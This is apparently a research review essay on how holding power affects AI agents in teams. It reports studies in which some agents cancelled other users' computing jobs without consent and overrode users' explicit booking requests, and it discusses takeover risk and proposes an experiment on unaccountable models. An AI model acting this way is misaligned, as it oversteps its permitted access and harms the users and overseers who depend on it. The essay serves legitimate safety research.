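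Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. Teams with both measures matched single agents in the sepsis task and, for every model except Opus 4.6, nearly matched them in the news task. Giving one agent more power thus made the team safer, at least when the power came with a clear duty. Without such a duty, a leader may just delegate. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), agents designed to imitate people led groups during an emergency, and two-thirds of the leaders told others to help but did not help directly.

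*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person but shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group booking or a queue for software changes. In all four settings, the group generally did worse than a single agent serving everyone. For example, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents sharing the computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent. The single agent had the most power, but it also knew what everyone wanted and had no user to favour.

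The computing budget also tested how agents use power over each other, because any agent could cancel another user's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or reduced other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. The group usually did better in runs where this happened, so the interference was not always harmful.

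Opus 5 was less considerate in the group bookings. In 72% of its team runs, at least one agent made a change that went against another user's explicit request, such as adding an item the user had declined. Missing information probably explains many of these failures, because agents often completed an order before they received the relevant message. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings and made agents read their messages before paying, 73% of Opus 5's runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the bookings were rerun unchanged. Letting only a team leader complete the order hardly helped (47%), although leaders improved how teams shared the computing budget. In the clinic, telling agents to book urgent patients on the same day and to act on what they heard raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%.

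### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and conduct the company wants from its models. It counts "any kind of global takeover" among the most catastrophic outcomes, whether AI systems or people are responsible. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, "concentrate power in illegitimate ways". People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to serve as a similar check.

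The constitution also covers power that Claude itself holds. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to use such power with restraint, refuse power it should not have, watch for ways that power could distort its judgement, and cooperate with people who oversee or revoke that power. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as intended.

Existing tests cover these provisions only indirectly. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much models help users who want to shift power, but it doesn't test how models use power of their own. Srinivasan and colleagues used the constitution's ethical standards to score business proposals, some of them for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate voters. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored lower than a single agent, but teams with an independent ethics lead scored higher than the single agent. However, Anthropic released Opus 4.1 before it published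 the constitution, and most of the newer models had smaller gaps between teams and single agents. Opus 5's refusal to cancel other users' jobs is the sort of restraint the constitution asks for, but that test covered only one setting.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments shows whether a model with real responsibilities treats people worse when they have less power to challenge it. A direct test would give a model an ordinary job, such as dividing computing time among several users, and keep the job title and instructions the same while randomly varying whether the users could appeal against its decisions or replace it. Nothing would tell the model to put itself first, but it would need something to gain at the users' expense, such as computing time for a task of its own, and it would have to believe the job was real. Repeating the test with more capable models would show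 whether being unaccountable changes a model's conduct more as its ability grows, as the thesis suggests.

Real conversations could also provide some evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes users who call a model "Master" or treat it as a god. Some of them let it decide whom to marry or whether to change careers. Researchers could check whether models give these users worse or more self-serving advice than they give people who argue back.

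Testing whether power changes a model's values would require further training. Researchers could train one copy of the model in the unaccountable job and another in the accountable one, then give both a new job with no power over anyone. If the first copy still treated people worse than the second did, holding power would have changed its values, not just its opportunities to act on them.
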